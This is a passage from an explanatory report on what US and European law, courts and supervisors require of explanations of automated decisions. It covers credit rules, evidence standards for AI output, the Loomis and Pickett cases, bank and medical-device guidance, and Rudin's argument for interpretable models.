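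The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, applied the rule to complex models in two circulars. Circular 2022-03 says that a creditor may not use a model for a decision if it can't give specific and accurate reasons, and that the algorithm's complexity is no defence. It also warns that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model and that the creditor must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. Under Circular 2023-03, a creditor using the bureau's sample form, a checklist of common reasons, may not tick the nearest box if the real reason is something else. For example, "purchasing history" is probably too vague if the creditor cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shops and what she buys.

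Circulars are guidance, which new leadership can easily withdraw; in May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice. The duty to give accurate reasons rests on the regulation and its commentary, so it applies whether or not these two circulars remain in force. The sentence about validating approximations is the closest any of these US texts comes to an express rule about surrogates, but it has the weakest legal footing because it depends on the circulars.

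California has moved closer to the European model. In 2025 its privacy agency adopted rules on technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant matters such as employment, housing, education, health care and lending. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Consumers can then ask for the outcome and for the system's logic, in enough detail to understand how it processed their personal information to generate an output about them. But a business may decide for itself to leave out trade secrets, whereas in the EU a court or authority would settle the dispute. California's privacy law also exempts data already covered by federal financial privacy law, so the rules don't apply to much ordinary lending.

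Colorado's position is less settled. Its 2024 AI law, SB 24-205, would have entitled people to the principal reasons for an adverse decision, including how and to what degree the AI system contributed. It left enforcement to the state's attorney general alone. The legislature postponed the law to June 2026 and then took up the subject again with SB 26-189. The 2024 wording therefore shows how a legislature can extend the credit rule to other fields, but it isn't a reliable guide to what Coloradans can now demand.

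### Who is owed what

In the table, "expressly" means that the legal text or its official commentary requires the information to describe the system or the decision accurately. "By implication" means that the duty would make little sense if the information could be inaccurate.

| Text | Who receives it | What they receive | Is faithfulness required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15, as the Court of Justice reads it | person subject to a solely automated decision | concise account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data | by implication in the article; the Court's words "actually applied" make it plain |
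| Dutch draft guidance (not binding) | the same person | general explanation beforehand; on request, her data, their weights and their link to the outcome | by implication, with doubts about SHAP and LIME and a refusal of language models' self-explanations |
| AI Act Article 13 (from December 2027 for Annex III systems) | organisation using a high-risk system | instructions that help it to interpret the output | expressly for the instructions, which must be correct; no standard for individual explanations |
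| AI Act Annex IV (same date) | supervisory authorities | technical file with general logic and design choices | by implication |
| AI Act Article 86 (starting date open to argument) | person affected by a decision that uses an Annex III system | role of the system and main elements of the decision | not in its wording; courts could infer it from "meaningful" |
| Consumer Credit Directive (from 20 November 2026) | consumer whose credit assessment involves automated processing | clear and comprehensible explanation, including the logic | not in its wording; courts could infer it as they did for the GDPR |
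| Regulation B | US applicant who is refused credit | specific principal reasons | expressly, but only about which factors counted |
| California's rules (existing users by January 2027) | consumer subject to a significant automated decision | logic of the system as it processed her information, and the outcome | by implication |
| Colorado's 2024 law (since overtaken) | person subject to an adverse decision | principal reasons and the AI system's contribution | by implication |

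## What courts and supervisors ask when an explanation is used as evidence

If the refused applicant sues, the lender's explanation of its model has to withstand challenge from an opposing expert and scrutiny by a judge. AI can figure in a court case in two roles, and a ruling about one can be a poor guide to the other.

Often the AI's output is itself the evidence. For example, a program compares DNA from a gun with a suspect's DNA and reports how well they match, and the prosecution offers the result to show that the suspect held the gun. The court has to decide whether the program compares DNA reliably. An explanation of how the program works would be evidence that it does, and so would a good record in tests.

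In other cases the parties disagree about what the model did. A borrower claims that a lender's model counted her house move against her, the lender denies it, and an expert offers a heatmap or a circuit as evidence. A model can predict defaults very well and still have done what she alleges, so the court can't settle the dispute from the model's accuracy and needs an explanation it can rely on.

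### The test for expert evidence

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. The party calling an expert must show that it is more likely than not that her knowledge will help the judge or jury, that she has enough facts or data, that her principles and methods are reliable, and that she has applied them reliably to the case. Rulemakers added that standard to the rule's text in 2023. Many courts had been leaving these requirements for the jury to weigh, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the rules.

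Judges assess a method's reliability using *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). In that case, the Supreme Court suggested considering whether the technique can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it errs, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it. No single factor is decisive. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the approach to engineers and other experts who aren't scientists, and let judges choose the factors that suit the case. Some states, including New York, still use the older *Frye* test, under which judges consider only general acceptance.

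*Daubert* also requires "fit" between the evidence and the question. In the Court's example, knowing the moon's phase can help a jury decide whether a night was dark, but not whether a man was unusually likely to behave irrationally that night.

No published US decision appears to have applied this test to a neural-network circuit, so we can only infer how a judge would do so.

### A heatmap and a circuit on the witness stand

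Suppose the applicant with both flags sues the lender that refuses only people with both. She claims over the house move, and has to prove that she would have got the loan if she hadn't moved. The lender's expert produces a heatmap of her application form that highlights two boxes equally. He testifies that the move was only half the reason, so the lender would have refused her anyway. Her expert describes a circuit in which a single unit produces all the risk, and only when both flags are present.

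The heatmap fails on fit because the points lender's heatmap looks the same, even though that lender would have refused her anyway. A judge could exclude the expert's conclusion for this reason without deciding whether heatmaps are good science. The circuit does fit the question, but so does running the model again with the move flag cleared, which takes less work and which a jury can follow at once. A party who can run the model will rarely need a circuit to prove a point like this.

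Both experts can test their claims. If the bright parts of a heatmap matter most, altering them should change the output more than altering the dim parts. But an image with a patch blanked out may be unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the image is odd rather than because the patch mattered. The applicant's expert can switch off the unit she described. In a large network she would need further tests, because other components sometimes take over when one is switched off. Because Rule 702 covers how a method is applied to the facts of the case, both experts should run their tests on this lender's model. A method's original experiments on animal photographs wouldn't establish much about loans.

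Peer review has the same limitation. Researchers have published Grad-CAM and SHAP at major conferences and have published criticisms of both, while laboratories have published much of the research on circuits on their own websites. Any reviewers of this work judged a general method, and nobody outside the lawsuit will have reviewed the circuit in one lender's network.

An expert can easily quote the wrong error rate. The lender's expert might say that the model misjudges only 5% of borrowers, but the court needs to know how often the heatmap highlights an input that didn't matter or misses one that did. Measuring that requires cases in which the right explanation is known. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper on AI in finance, lists the lack of this "ground truth" among the main limitations of explanation techniques. Researchers have built artificial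 test cases to get round the problem, and a later section gives the results. For a circuit, the usual figure is the share of the network's performance that remains when the researcher keeps the circuit and disables everything else. If a circuit recovers 90% of the performance, the court can't treat the other 10% as the explanation's error rate, because the applicant's own case might fall within that 10%.

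Heatmaps and mechanistic explanations are both probably weakest on standards. A forensic laboratory follows a written protocol for handling samples. An expert making a heatmap chooses the layer of the network, the colour scale and, with SHAP, the values that replace absent features. An expert looking for a circuit chooses how small a component's effect must be for her to leave it out, and whether to switch components off by setting them to zero or to their average value. No accepted protocol fixes these choices, so an expert can try several combinations and show the court the result that suits her client. A later section covers whether independent analysts would find the same circuit.

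Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which feature importance and SHAP were the most widely used explanation methods among UK financial firms. A lawyer could present that as general acceptance, but firms may use a method to look for problems without accepting it as proof of how a model reached a decision. Critics such as Rudin dispute that it can prove this. Fewer people use circuits, and they would be hard to get admitted under *Frye*.

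A judge has little reason to rule for or against heatmaps in general, because a heatmap can support some claims and not others. An expert can use tests on the actual model to back the modest claim that the score changed when part of the scan was altered, but the heatmap doesn't support the much larger claim that the model ignored everything else. Similarly, a circuit can support a claim about what one component causes if the expert has switched that component off and reported what happened, but calling the circuit the complete mechanism would need far more evidence. Even when a heatmap meets Rule 702, the judge can still exclude it under Rule 403 if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as evidence. Heatmaps can mislead a jury because a coloured picture looks plausible whether or not it is faithful to the model.

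### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to experts, so a party can try to avoid it by not calling one. For example, Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, writes that no evidence rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator (abstract in Solum, 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*). The committee's example is facial recognition, where the witness may have "pressed the button" and not know how the system works.

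The committee proposed a new Rule 707 and released it for comment in August 2025. Under the proposal, "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's four requirements if Rule 702 would apply to the same conclusion from a witness. The rule would exempt output from simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers and scales.

The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) agenda book. The Department of Justice, whose representative had cast the only vote against publishing the draft, opposed the rule in a 13-page letter. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports the department's argument that the rule would serve little purpose because other rules already cover the evidence. The American Association for Justice, which represents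 trial lawyers, objected that "machine-generated" could cover routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* also describes a worry that a party with little money may be unable to hire an expert on a complex system. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) points out that a reliability hearing would probably require the error rates, training data and validation studies that makers of proprietary tools are reluctant to disclose.

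People also disagreed about whether parties already offer AI evidence without an expert. In a packet of testimony from U.S. Courts (2026), one witness reports that he searched the case law in January 2026 and found no example of anyone offering a generative AI's conclusions without one. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties already present AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Both accounts could be right, because the search covered only generative AI, and when nobody objects to a piece of evidence, there is usually no ruling to find.

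In May 2026 the committee revised the draft. It replaced "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", added a duty to give the other side notice, and dropped the exemption for simple instruments. The party offering the evidence would ordinarily have to provide an expert "to explain how the system of artificial intelligence reliably produced the evidence", though the court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

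When nobody can explain how a system works, the draft's explanatory note advises that in most cases the court should find that the party offering the evidence hasn't shown the method to be reliable. The party can overcome this by having an expert describe how the machine was trained and by producing, for example, validation studies with a low error rate. The note also lists questions for judges to consider, including whether the validation resembled the case at hand, whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, whether independent evaluators have access to the system, and whether the opponent has learned enough about "how and why the process works".

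Under this draft, either explanation or testing can show that a system is reliable. That makes sense for DNA software, where the court wants to know about the DNA. It doesn't work for the borrower's lawsuit, because ten thousand correct predictions of default wouldn't show whether her house move counted against her.

The draft names no explanation method, and it isn't clear whether it would cover a heatmap offered without an expert. The draft defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. The program that draws a heatmap does none of these, but it computes the heatmap from a network that does.

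Not everyone agrees that the expert rules are the right model. Bellin looks instead to hearsay, the rule that keeps out most statements made outside court. The committee thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program.

Rule 707 remains a draft. In May the committee decided not to send the revised text out for comment, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that month that no version could take effect for more than three years. A September report from U.S. Courts (2026) lists the rule as still under consideration. On 15 October the committee heard from panels of experts in Boston, who struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from "ordinary uses of software", according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys,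 Judges Protest* (2026) reported that by November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

Ontario may act sooner. Its Civil Rules Committee has sent the province's attorney general a proposal that would make parties disclose the AI system, its training methods and the prompts, according to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026). An opponent would learn a good deal about where a result came from, but not how the network computed it.

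### What courts required when the workings were hidden

Judges dealt with secret programs well before anyone drafted Rule 707. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing a report that included COMPAS scores rating him a high risk for reoffending. The company that made COMPAS treated the weighting of its factors as a trade secret, and Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the scores without being able to examine them.

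The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check whether his answers to the questionnaire were correct, even though he couldn't see what the program did with them. It required future reports to carry a written warning about the secrecy of the method, the lack of a validation study on Wisconsin's population, and doubts about how the tool classified minority offenders. It also held that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that the judge must give independent reasons for the sentence.

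Although a warning like this is easy to give, judges will find it hard to use. A judge who reads that nobody has validated COMPAS in Wisconsin doesn't learn whether it overstates the defendant's risk, or by how much. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's limited understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case.

*Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) went better for the people the program had scored. The school district used a statistical system, EVAAS, to estimate how much each teacher had raised pupils' test results, and could dismiss teachers with low scores. The company behind EVAAS kept its software secret from the teachers and the district, and the district admitted that it didn't verify the scores. The teachers' expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could, but still couldn't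 reproduce the scores. Errors were also hard to correct, because recalculating one teacher's score could change all the others.

The federal court let the teachers' procedural due process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were right. It didn't order the company to reveal its secrets. The court said that if a public agency's policy of using a secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and let the algorithm stay secret. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they couldn't verify. The court wanted teachers to have a way to check the result, which is more than the Court of Justice later gave CK in her dispute with the Austrian credit assessor.

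In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered that the defence in a murder case be given access to the source code of TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular person. Prosecutors wanted to use the program's results as evidence. The developer had offered to let the defence inspect the roughly 170,000 lines of code, but on very restrictive terms, and the prosecution had argued that published validation studies were enough.

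The New Jersey court didn't accept validation studies as a substitute for examining the DNA software itself. People connected with the developer had written many of the studies, and independent review of other DNA software had found faults that validation had missed. The court held that the defence could examine the code and related documents under a protective order, so that the judge could decide whether the program was reliable. Its refusal to rely on validation alone is in some tension with the draft note to Rule 707, although under the note courts would at least consider whether the evaluators were independent.

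In 2023 the same court applied *Pickett* to facial recognition in *State v. Arteaga* and ordered prosecutors to hand over information about the system's design, database and error rates.

COMPAS, EVAAS and TrueAllele were all secret, but nobody suggested that their makers didn't understand them. With a neural network, an order to produce the source code could reveal very little. The code may be a few hundred lines for training and running the network, while what the network has learned is stored in millions of numbers. An expert would need those numbers and the ability to run the model on cases of her choosing. A court that wants to give a defendant what Pickett got should order both.

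More recent disputes have often concerned experts who use generative AI themselves. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York probate case, an expert had checked his damages figures with Microsoft's Copilot. He couldn't recall what he had typed or explain how Copilot worked. The court entered the same question into Copilot on three computers and got three slightly different figures. It held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that the court should first hold a hearing on its admissibility.

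*Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, in the federal court in Connecticut, may matter more for explanations. A magistrate judge ordered the foundation to produce the prompts that its expert, the historian of science Naomi Oreskes, had given an AI tool. The judge treated the prompts as part of her methodology, which the other side is entitled to examine. *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (Scarinci Hollenbeck, December 2026) reports that the order was on hold pending review by the district judge. If prompts are methodology, then so are the baseline for a SHAP calculation and the neighbourhood for a LIME surrogate. An opponent could also ask for every heatmap an expert made before choosing one. Such records can be damaging. In a Texas case, 3M's expert handed over some 350 pages of ChatGPT history, including a request to "show how 3M is 0% at fault".

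### Bank supervisors

Supervisors can act without a lawsuit. US bank examiners, for example, can inspect a bank's records and question its staff about a model that has never harmed anyone. From 2011 their main guidance on models was SR 11-7, in which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) asked banks to document how their models worked, have independent people check them, and compare predictions with results. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that the agencies also expected the business staff who used a model to be able to question its assumptions when the outputs didn't make sense.

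On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) (SR 26-2). The new guidance keeps the idea of "effective challenge", meaning criticism by experts who are independent of the model's developers and have enough standing to get the model changed. Validators still have to assess whether a model is conceptually sound. For some models, that can mean examining the theory behind them. For others, "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models may be more practical.

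That phrase is as specific as the guidance gets. It doesn't name heatmaps, SHAP, surrogates or circuits, and it gives no test for whether an interpretability measure is faithful. A bank could run SHAP on its credit model and call that an interpretability measure, and an examiner who doubted the numbers would have to base that doubt on something other than the guidance.

The guidance is also weak by design. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors won't criticize a bank just for ignoring it, though the agencies can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. It excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Much of the research on circuits concerns language models, so the guidance leaves out the systems with the most developed mechanistic accounts. The agencies plan to ask the public for information on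 AI models, including generative and agentic AI, according to the consulting firm KPMG.

A bank that buys a model may not receive the code, the data or the method, but the guidance still expects the bank to develop an understanding of the model's design and performance. The United Arab Emirates' central bank is stricter and, according to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, treats a third-party model as unfit for purpose if the firm using it doesn't fully understand it.

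*Managing explanations* is the fullest treatment of the subject by people close to bank supervision. It comes from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, and it isn't binding. Unlike the US guidance, it names specific methods: SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations. Its table of their limitations includes explanations that don't represent the model's actual decision, change drastically after a small change in the input, or seem plausible but mislead. Its only mention of mechanistic techniques is one word in a footnote that lists approaches to generative AI.

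Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that supervisors apply existing rules more intensively to riskier models, and that a model nobody can explain counts as riskier. The demand for explanation is therefore strongest for the models that are hardest to explain. They suggest that supervisors may have to accept less explainability in return for better performance, provided that banks add safeguards. A supervisor could restrict models that calculate a bank's required capital to certain kinds of risk, or set a minimum requirement that applies even when the model's result is lower.

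Insurance supervisors have gone a little further in endorsing particular tools. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise a 2025 paper by the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, which suggests that an insurer could deploy a complex system provided it also uses something like Shapley values or LIME. One of its examples is a notice telling a customer that driving history had a 40% impact on her premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. Like the loan applicant's "0.5 and 0.5", these percentages don't support the conclusion she might reasonably draw, that moving house could save her up to a fifth of the premium.

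Attribution scores are safer for a supervisor to use than for a customer, who usually has nothing else to go on. If an attribution suggests that a credit model relies heavily on postcode, an examiner can ask the bank to rerun the model with different postcodes. She can treat the attribution as a lead, and if it is false, she loses an afternoon.

### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) bases its approach to explanation on what a device's users need to know. In June 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published guiding principles on transparency for machine-learning medical devices. Under these principles, manufacturers should communicate a device's intended use, development and performance, along with its logic "when available". A manufacturer may therefore follow the principles even if nobody can explain its network, as long as it reports clearly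 how well the device works and where it fails. The principles don't mention heatmaps, surrogates or internal mechanisms.

The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 has a similar emphasis. It recommends that manufacturers describe the model, the data behind it and its performance in different patient groups. It also includes a sample "model card", a short summary of such facts for users.

Under the federal 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that makes recommendations to doctors is exempt from regulation as a medical device, but only if the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so adding a heatmap to a program that reads scans doesn't exempt it from FDA regulation.

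Two coloured pictures of the same scan can also require different evidence. Some devices output marks showing where they detect a possible tumour, and a manufacturer can check those marks against outlines drawn by radiologists or against biopsies. A heatmap over the same scan may instead indicate which areas influenced the network's score. A radiologist's outline can't confirm that, because the network may have responded to something other than the tumour, such as a label in the corner of the image. If the heatmap highlighted the tumour in that case, it would match the outline but be wrong about what influenced the score.

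## The view that high-stakes decisions need models that can be read directly

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks it is a mistake to ask for better explanations of unreadable models when the stakes are high. She wants lenders, hospitals and courts to use models that people can read, so that nobody needs a second model to explain the first. She and Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke, later applied the argument to criminal justice. *The Right to a Glass Box* (Garrett and Rudin, 2024) argues that defendants should have a right to such models, based largely on rights the US Constitution already gives them.

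### The argument against surrogates

If a surrogate agreed with the lender's model in every case, the lender could discard the model and use the surrogate, which people can read. A surrogate that sometimes disagrees misdescribes how the model treats some applicants. Rudin gives the example of a surrogate that matches the model 90% of the time and so misdescribes it 10% of the time. An applicant can't tell from the explanation whether it is wrong in her case. Rudin concludes that people can't trust such explanations, or the model behind them. If so, a refusal of credit or a prison sentence shouldn't rest on such a model.

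Garrett and Rudin add that explanations tend to be wrong about cases close to the decision boundary. Suppose a surrogate disagrees with the lender's model on 1,000 of 10,000 applicants, all of them among the 2,000 whose scores are nearest the cut-off. The lender can truthfully report 90% agreement, but the surrogate agrees with the model on only half of the borderline applicants. These applicants have the most reason to contest a refusal, since a small mistake in their data could have caused it.

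The first step of the argument works for a surrogate of the whole model, but not for one that covers a single case, which can be accurate about that case without being the model. For example, the narrow surrogate described earlier for the both-flags lender, $-1 + A + B$, is exactly right for the applicant with both flags. But it gives people with no flags a nonsensical risk of −1, so the lender couldn't use it as its model.

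The argument also has a gap because the lender can find out who is in the 10%, even though the applicant can't. The lender can run both the model and the surrogate on her application and discard the surrogate if they disagree. This catches every case in the 10%, but not cases where the surrogate matches the model's decision and gives the wrong reason for it, as Rudin suspects of ProPublica's surrogate for COMPAS. To catch those, the lender has to test each statement in its letter, as described earlier.

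Some explanations of an unreadable model may still be trustworthy, but the applicant has to trust the company that refused her to have run those tests and reported the results honestly. With a readable model, she could do the calculation herself. CK, the woman refused a €10 phone contract in Austria, could not do this.

Rudin doesn't object to short explanations. She describes a credit model that refuses anyone who meets at least one condition on a list, such as "at least four bad past trades" or "at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades". The list could contain hundreds of conditions, but an applicant needs to see only the one she met. That reason is complete whatever else is in her file, and it comes straight from the model. (If she meets two conditions, the lender should tell her about both, or she may fix one and find that the lender still refuses her.)

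### What a defendant could do with a scoresheet

Garrett and Rudin's most practical argument is about mistakes in the data. Criminal records are often incomplete. In 2021, for example, Virginia's sentencing commission reported that 49% of the drug cases it examined didn't record the type of drug. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, and Rudin calculates that if people enter 1% of them wrongly, more than half of forms will contain an error. If the errors are independent, the figure is about 73%, compared with 3% for a model with three inputs.

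Readable models also make mistakes easier to correct. Garrett and Rudin reproduce a worksheet used in New Mexico to score the risk that a defendant will commit a new crime before trial:

| Fact about the defendant | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | 2 |
| Another charge pending at the time of the offence | 3 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 |
| Earlier felony conviction | 1 |
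| Earlier violent convictions | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 1 for one, 2 for more |
| Earlier sentence of incarceration | 2 |

A 21-year-old with a pending charge and no convictions scores 5 out of 13 on the worksheet. If a court had dismissed that charge before the new arrest and nobody updated the record, his lawyer can quickly show that the score should be 2. The judge can also see that the worksheet doesn't account for the seriousness of the current charge, and can consider the seriousness separately. COMPAS leaves it out too, but Rudin thinks many judges may not know that.

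Some of these benefits don't require a readable model. Loomis could check his answers to the COMPAS questionnaire without knowing the formula, although he couldn't tell which mistakes would have changed his score. Several of the court cases Garrett and Rudin cite are about secrecy. New York City refused to disclose the code of its DNA program, the Forensic Statistical Tool, until a federal judge ordered it to. Experts then found serious flaws, and the city stopped using the program. Garrett and Rudin acknowledge that nobody had designed the program to be unreadable. They distinguish a transparent model, whose formula is public, from an interpretable one, whose formula people can follow. The New York case supports transparency more directly than interpretability.

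Garrett and Rudin's constitutional argument does apply to models too complex to understand. US prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the defendant, and the defendant has a right to confront the witnesses against him. If the prosecution's expert can't say how a program reached its result, disclosure and cross-examination achieve little. Garrett and Rudin also read Rule 702 as requiring proof that the method worked in this case, so a good average record isn't enough. They admit that courts have mostly not given defendants relief on these grounds, and suggest that judges may have accepted a "myth" that unreadable models predict better.

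### The cost in accuracy

The best-known evidence against the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a model short enough to memorise. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, with Rudin among them, wrote an algorithm called CORELS that searches for the best list of if-then rules. It minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f \text{ misclassifies case } i\big] + \lambda \cdot \text{size}(f)$$

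The first term is the share of past cases that the list $f$ gets wrong, and the second is a penalty for each rule. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if the rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point. It also proves that no other list built from the same candidate rules would do better on that measure. On data from Broward County, Florida, it produced this model of who would be rearrested within two years:

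1. If the person is aged 18 to 20 and male, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Angelino and colleagues tested CORELS on ten portions of the data, each time using rules it had learned from the rest. CORELS was right in 66.5% of cases on average, against 66.0% for COMPAS. Accuracy varied by nearly two percentage points between portions, so the half-point difference is weak evidence that CORELS is more accurate.

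COMPAS isn't a machine-learning model, so this comparison is weaker evidence against complex models than people often assume. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin says its documentation suggests that people could read it if the company published it. The result shows that Broward County gained no accuracy from buying a secret model. The better evidence about complexity is that the rule lists also matched the accuracy of random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees and are hard to read.

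Both models were also wrong about a third of the time, and a court might reasonably decide to use neither. Garrett and Rudin say they aren't necessarily recommending AI in criminal justice. Anyone who reads the first rule can see that it predicts arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, including those with no record, but not for women of the same age, and a defence lawyer would object to that. Angelino and colleagues warn against using such models to make policy, because the models don't identify causes or account for how serious different errors are.

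Rudin reports that readable models predicted loan defaults as well as unreadable ones on data from the credit-scoring company FICO. In 2018 FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team entered a readable additive model instead and won one of the prizes. In an earlier project on electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%, and her team gained more by reading the results, finding mistakes in the data and trying again.

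These are all tabular data, in which each column already means something, such as age or number of missed payments. Garrett and Rudin say that most modern methods are about equally accurate on such data. They also make a stronger claim, with less evidence, that black boxes do worse in criminal justice. They cite a study, co-written by Rudin, in which readable models outperformed COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment. But the Public Safety Assessment is itself a points worksheet, so outperforming it doesn't show that readable models are better than black boxes. Their remaining argument is that people make more mistakes with models they can't check, which is plausible but isn't a measured difference in accuracy.

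Most of these comparisons come from Rudin and her collaborators and date from 2022 or earlier. Garrett and Rudin accept that new systems might soon show a large advantage. Small differences can also matter commercially. A bank making a million lending decisions would make 10,000 more mistakes with a model one percentage point less accurate, and the Broward test was too small to detect a gap of that size reliably. A bank choosing a model in 2026 would have to run the comparison on its own data.

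### The Rashomon set

Rudin's explanation for these ties is that the data often permit many models that are about equally good. She calls them the Rashomon set, a name that recalls the film in which several witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. In symbols, if $L(f)$ is a model's error and $f^{*}$ is the best model available, the set is

$$R(\epsilon) = \{\, f : L(f) \le L(f^{*}) + \epsilon \,\}$$

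where $\epsilon$ is the extra error that the user will tolerate.

The two lenders show how such ties can arise. Suppose a bank has records of 1,000 past borrowers, 40 of whom had exactly one flag. The both-flags model and the points model disagree only about those 40. If 20 of them defaulted and 20 repaid, each model is wrong about 20, so they are equally accurate overall. Such ties are more common when chance has a larger effect on the outcome. Rudin hypothesizes that a large set of equally good models probably includes a simple one, but she doesn't claim that one always exists. Even where one does, finding it can be computationally hard, though CORELS took less than a minute on the Broward data.

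Rudin sees an advantage in having many good models, because experts can choose the one that makes most sense to them. But for the 40 people with one flag, that choice decides whether they get a loan, and accuracy gives no reason to prefer either model. If both models are readable, an applicant can at least see that the lender made a choice and ask for a justification.

### Images, free text and language models

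The main objection is that many important decisions depend on scans, photographs or documents, and nobody has a short rule list that handles these nearly as well as a neural network. Garrett and Rudin concede that neural networks are currently the best technique for such raw data. The Rashomon argument is also weaker here, because chance affects whether someone will be rearrested but usually not whether a photograph shows a sparrow, so there is less reason to expect a simple model to match a complex one.

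Rudin proposes building networks that show part of their reasoning. She and her colleagues added a "prototype layer" to networks that identify birds. During training, the layer picks out typical parts of training photographs, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. The network then scores how closely parts of a new photograph resemble those prototypes, and uses a weighted sum of the scores to predict the species. The explanation consists of the prototypes and scores the network used to make its prediction, so it isn't post-hoc. Rudin reports that these networks were roughly as accurate as the ones they were adapted from.

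A prototype network is easier to read than an ordinary one, but it can't be read directly like the New Mexico worksheet. A birdwatcher can see that the network matched one bird's head to another's, but not what made them similar, because the similarity score depends on unreadable layers underneath, which may have responded to the background colour. Rudin treats interpretability as a spectrum whose meaning depends on the field. That is sensible for research, but a law requiring "interpretable" models would have to specify how far along the spectrum a model must be.

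One of Rudin's medical examples partly undercuts her argument for interpretable models. Researchers found that a network reading chest X-rays had picked up on the word "portable", which indicated the type of machine rather than the condition of the patient's lungs. Rudin says an interpretable model, or "even an explainable model", would have exposed the problem. If so, a post-hoc explanation can be good enough to find a fault, even if nobody should use it to justify a diagnosis.

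Forensic scientists face the objection in court that their models can't be read directly. *From understanding to justifying* points out that in most forensic fields no statistical model is both explainable and suitable for measuring the strength of evidence. Deep networks in biometrics measure it very well, can be validated, and are less prone to bias than human experts. A court that excludes the network may therefore rely on a human examiner who is less accurate and whose judgement is also hard to inspect.

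Garrett and Rudin are willing to go without some of these systems. Several dozen US localities have stopped using facial recognition, and Garrett and Rudin call this an appropriate response where no glass box version exists. They are less concerned about its use at airport security, provided the government shows that the system is reliable and doesn't discriminate. Their position is consistent, but going without a system means losing its benefits, which is hard to reconcile with their statement in *Letter to White House* that "nothing will be lost" by requiring transparency.

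This view is hardest to apply to language models. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, agrees with Rudin's criticism of post-hoc methods but argues that her solution assumed organisations could still choose a readable model. "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree," he writes. He proposes using the language model to read documents and a Bayesian network, a diagram of named facts linked by probabilities, to do the reasoning. In a benefits claim, the language model would extract the applicant's income, residence and employment status from her papers. The Bayesian network would work out her eligibility from those facts and send the language model back to the documents if the facts were inconsistent.

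A claimant could then see that the system had recorded her as employed and show that she had lost her job. But if the language model misread her letter in a way that fitted the other facts, the network would accept the mistake, so somebody still has to show her the extracted facts. Leonelli's design is a proposal without test results, and he says that translating ordinary language into the network's variables remains unsolved. The design also suits decisions with explicit criteria, such as benefit claims, better than judgments about whether a witness statement is believable.

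### The rule they propose

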